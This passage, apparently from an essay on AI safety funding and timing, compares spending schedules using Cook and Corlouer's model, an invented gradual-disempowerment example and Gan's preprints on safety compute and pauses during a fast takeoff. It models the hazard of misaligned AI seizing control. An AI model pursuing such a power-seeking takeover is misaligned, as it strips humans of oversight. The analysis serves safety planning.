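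The calculation starts with a $4 billion fund that grows by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%. It assumes a 2% chance each year that something else makes the work irrelevant, and a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. On these and similar guesses, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of the fund each year during the 2020s. The highest rate applies if AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and is hard to make safe. The lowest applies if AGI is equally hard to make safe but its median arrival date is 2050. Actual funders were spending at most 3%.

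The gain from better timing also depends on when AGI is expected. At medium difficulty, the best schedule improved the result over steady 4% spending by 39% with a median AGI date of 2030, and by 15% with a median of 2040. In the hard case with a median of 2050, the improvement was less than 2%. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate was 4–6%, though he had run few simulations.

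The funder should spend faster if other catastrophes are more likely, and more slowly if the fund grows slowly. A funder with little money does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

An alarm six months before AGI improves the result by 36% if the funder can spend a tenth of its remaining money before AGI arrives. With such an alarm, the best schedule also spends more before the alarm, rather than saving more for afterwards. This is probably because Cook and Corlouer expect money to achieve little in those six months. Doubling late spending adds less than 4% to the new research, while having twice as much earlier research makes the late work 23% more productive. The warning period for a gradual failure might last for years, with less panic and secrecy, so late money would probably achieve more than it does in the model.

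In their model, Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. For research as a whole, they chose a decay rate of 3% a year, which would leave about 43% still useful by then.

Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs, and sometimes no more than that. The two authors think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. This matters a great deal here because Davidson expects AI to do most of the later research anyway. The model is also too optimistic about saving. More than half of the wealth behind its $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication.

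In this model, preparedness matters only on the day AGI arrives, whereas in a gradual failure it would matter every year. A funder who expected caseworkers to start leaving soon would have to spend some of the money before they did, even if the final loss of influence was decades away.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a gradual failure has a 0.2 probability of starting early, after people have done only 10 units of relevant work, and a 0.8 probability of starting late, after 200 units. A unit could be one team's work for a year. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so an extra unit in each case is worth the probability of that case divided by the total work done in it.

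A unit of work done now counts in full if the failure comes early. If it comes late, half the value survives, which is a carry-over of 0.5. So a unit now is worth

0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.8/200 = 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.022

A unit of effort saved for the late period is worth 0.8/200 = 0.004, and it does no good if the failure comes early. Only the relative size of these values matters, and a unit spent now is worth 5.5 times as much as one saved. Almost all of the value of working now comes from the less likely case of an early failure, where hardly anyone else will have done any work.

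One way regulation might change this is by doing part of the job that technical work would otherwise have to do. If laws prevented 40% of failures in both cases, a unit of effort would be worth 0.0132 now and 0.0024 later, and the ratio would still be 5.5. Such laws would be a reason to move some researchers to other threats, but not for those who stay to wait.

Laws might instead buy time. Suppose they turn an early failure into a late one with probability *b*. The early case then has a probability of 0.2(1 − *b*) and the late case 0.8 + 0.2*b*, so

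- a unit now is worth 0.2(1 − *b*)/10 + 0.5(0.8 + 0.2*b*)/200 = 0.022 − 0.0195*b*
- a late unit is worth (0.8 + 0.2*b*)/200 = 0.004 + 0.001*b*

The two are equal when *b* = 0.018/0.0205, or about 0.88. Waiting does more good only if regulation would delay nearly nine out of ten early failures. That is a high standard for governments that have postponed their own rules on high-risk AI.

Defenders of waiting can add that AI will make later researchers more productive. If the late unit alone is twice as productive, it is worth 0.008 + 0.002*b*, and waiting is better once *b* exceeds about 0.65. This calculation would be right for one team with much better tools than everyone else.

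But Davidson expects AI to help everybody. If all late work becomes twice as productive, the 200 late units do the work of 400. The saved unit counts double but is added to twice as much work, so it is worth 2(0.8 + 0.2*b*)/400, the same as before AI helped. Only the unit done now changes in value. Because the late total is larger, its late-case value halves from 0.002 + 0.0005*b* to 0.001 + 0.00025*b*, and the threshold falls only from 0.88 to about 0.82. Even if AI made late work a thousand times as productive, *b* would have to exceed 0.76. And if AI solved the problem outright in the late case, an extra late unit would be worth nothing, and human researchers' work would matter only in the early case.

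### Which input decides

Without regulation, the example reduces to a short formula:

value now / value later = (odds of an early failure) × (late effort / early effort) + carry-over

In the example, this is 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 = 5.5. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value now / value later | Waiting wins if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0.88 |
| Nothing carries over | 5.0 | 0.76 |
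| Early failure has a probability of 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| People do 50 units before an early failure | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| People do 100 units before an early failure | 1.0 | 0 |
| A unit's value falls with the square root of effort | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| A unit's value doesn't fall with effort | 0.75 | Waiting wins at any *b* |

Carry-over matters least in this example, although people who want to wait often emphasise it. It decides the answer only when the rest of the formula comes to less than 1. The amount of early effort matters much more. Counting only the very few people who call their subject gradual disempowerment gives a small number, but researchers who work on flattery, scalable oversight or honest AI advisers may already be doing much of the same work. If they bring the early total to 100 units, the advantage of starting now disappears.

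How returns change with effort is just as important, and harder to estimate. Assuming logarithmic returns makes sense for a problem whose difficulty could be almost anything, but less so when researchers know roughly how much work a task takes. For example, a survey of 40 welfare agencies needs about twice as much work as a survey of 20 and may be about twice as useful.

The example also assumes an average project. A survey of experienced caseworkers has no value once they have retired, so waiting is never better. Detailed safeguards for an economy without human workers do nothing in the early case, so a unit of effort on them now is worth only the 0.002 that carries over, compared with 0.004 for a late unit. Even with the same dates, the formula therefore gives a higher value to doing the survey now and the safeguards later.

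### Safety knowledge during a fast takeoff

Two preprints from November 2026 work out how the value of safety research changes from month to month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company during a takeoff, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The company uses half its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers.

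The danger is a sudden, irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI, so the model concerns something close to a power-seeking takeover. The chance of catastrophe each month, called the hazard, depends on three things:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Because knowledge lasts, each month of research at the usual 5% share reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

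That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured it. The project's worked example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A year of research multiplies this by 0.356, leaving 0.493, and the danger of waiting adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 corresponds to the required 40% chance. The 75% is high compared with other estimates Gan cites, such as the medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

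The government in the model promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Gan's strategy for keeping both promises is called learn-then-replay. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then follows its original development schedule exactly, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, development needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety.

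This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69 times, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Below 0.57 times, no policy can satisfy both promises. But customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

Learn-then-replay puts most of the learning first, but it relies on early knowledge still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy requires safety research to be slightly more productive than the fitted value.

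### When a later pause is worth more

Gan also tests the main argument for waiting, that later research is better. The company pauses development once, for 12 months, and uses the freed computing power for safety work. The question is when the pause should start. In each row of the table, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
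|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Better research tools alone don't make it worth waiting, because the earlier pause protects more of the takeoff. Losing early knowledge alone makes a negligible difference. Waiting helps noticeably only when both happen, and even then it gains about three points. Because the company keeps 5% of its computing power in safety research before the pause, the last row is evidence for delaying an extra burst of work, not for stopping safety research until AI improves.

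A pause can also start too late. Late in the takeoff, the existing model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to protect. From about month 16, at the usual safety share, pausing for another month raises the total risk.

### Spending safety compute early

The second preprint, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines who should give up computing power for extra safety research, and when. Gan allows customers to lose services worth about two months' supply at the takeoff's average level. If the company spreads that loss evenly, it can raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reduces the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale, the chance falls to 51%. Customers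 lose the same value of services, and no model arrives later. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, this early schedule reduces it to 14%.

Early effort is better because knowledge gained early protects more of the takeoff, and customers lose less when models are weak and computing power is scarce. Late effort could be better only if safety research became more productive by over 5.5% a month, or more than threefold over the whole takeoff. That threshold depends on the assumption, among others, that the results of safety research depend on its share of computing power, not the amount. If a larger amount also helped, safety research would benefit from the company's growth as customers do, and the case for early effort would be weaker.

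### What changes if the failure is slow

Gan's percentages can't be used for gradual failure, which has no 18-month takeoff or single moment of catastrophe. The idea of a lasting stock of knowledge still applies, but several features of a slow failure would change when effort does most good.

In the main scenario, the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. A gradual failure would continue for as long as institutions kept handing decisions to AI, so knowledge gained late could still prevent a lot of harm. Gan also tries a version in which the danger continues. In that version, making the company do its research with older models, which slows development mostly near the end, reduces the risk by 30 points instead of 7. The pause with extra safety research reduces it by 55.5 points, compared with 54.8 in the main scenario.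 Late action is therefore more useful when the danger continues, and early action is about as useful as before.

A longer process also somewhat favors waiting. When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months and assumes both better tools and fading knowledge, the best pause starts in month 26 and gains about six points over an immediate one, twice as much as before. Over decades, knowledge might fade further. Safety research also wouldn't have to improve as quickly for late spending to be the better choice. By the formula in the second preprint, the required improvement might be little more than 0.7% a month if computing power doubled every three years instead of every six months.

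Other differences favor starting early. In the main scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, leaving plenty of time to learn beforehand. But the welfare agency might lose most of its caseworkers in the first few years, long before AI can run a ministry. Research on the caseworkers' skills also has to be done in sequence, so extra computing power would do little to speed it up.

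Customers also play a different role in a gradual failure. Gan treats serving them as a benefit that safety research takes away, but in a gradual failure, wide use of AI is part of how people lose influence. One policy in the first preprint stops all research and gives every chip to customers. That might prevent a takeover for a year, but it could also help agencies replace their staff with AI sooner.

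Buying time isn't always useful in these models. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan finds that extra months are valuable because of what people learn in them, and that without learning they only add exposure. For a short pause, the first preprint gives the rule

value of a pause = (what people learn) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of standing still)

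Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the welfare agency's total future hazard of permanently losing its judgement is 1, and that a year of research would remove 8% of it. If the agency stops buying new software for that year and the hazard during the pause is 0.03, the pause has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. But if caseworkers keep retiring and nobody replaces them, the hazard during the pause might be 0.12, and the pause would do more harm than good. A regulator who wanted to give researchers more time would therefore have to make the agency keep hiring as well as stop it automating.
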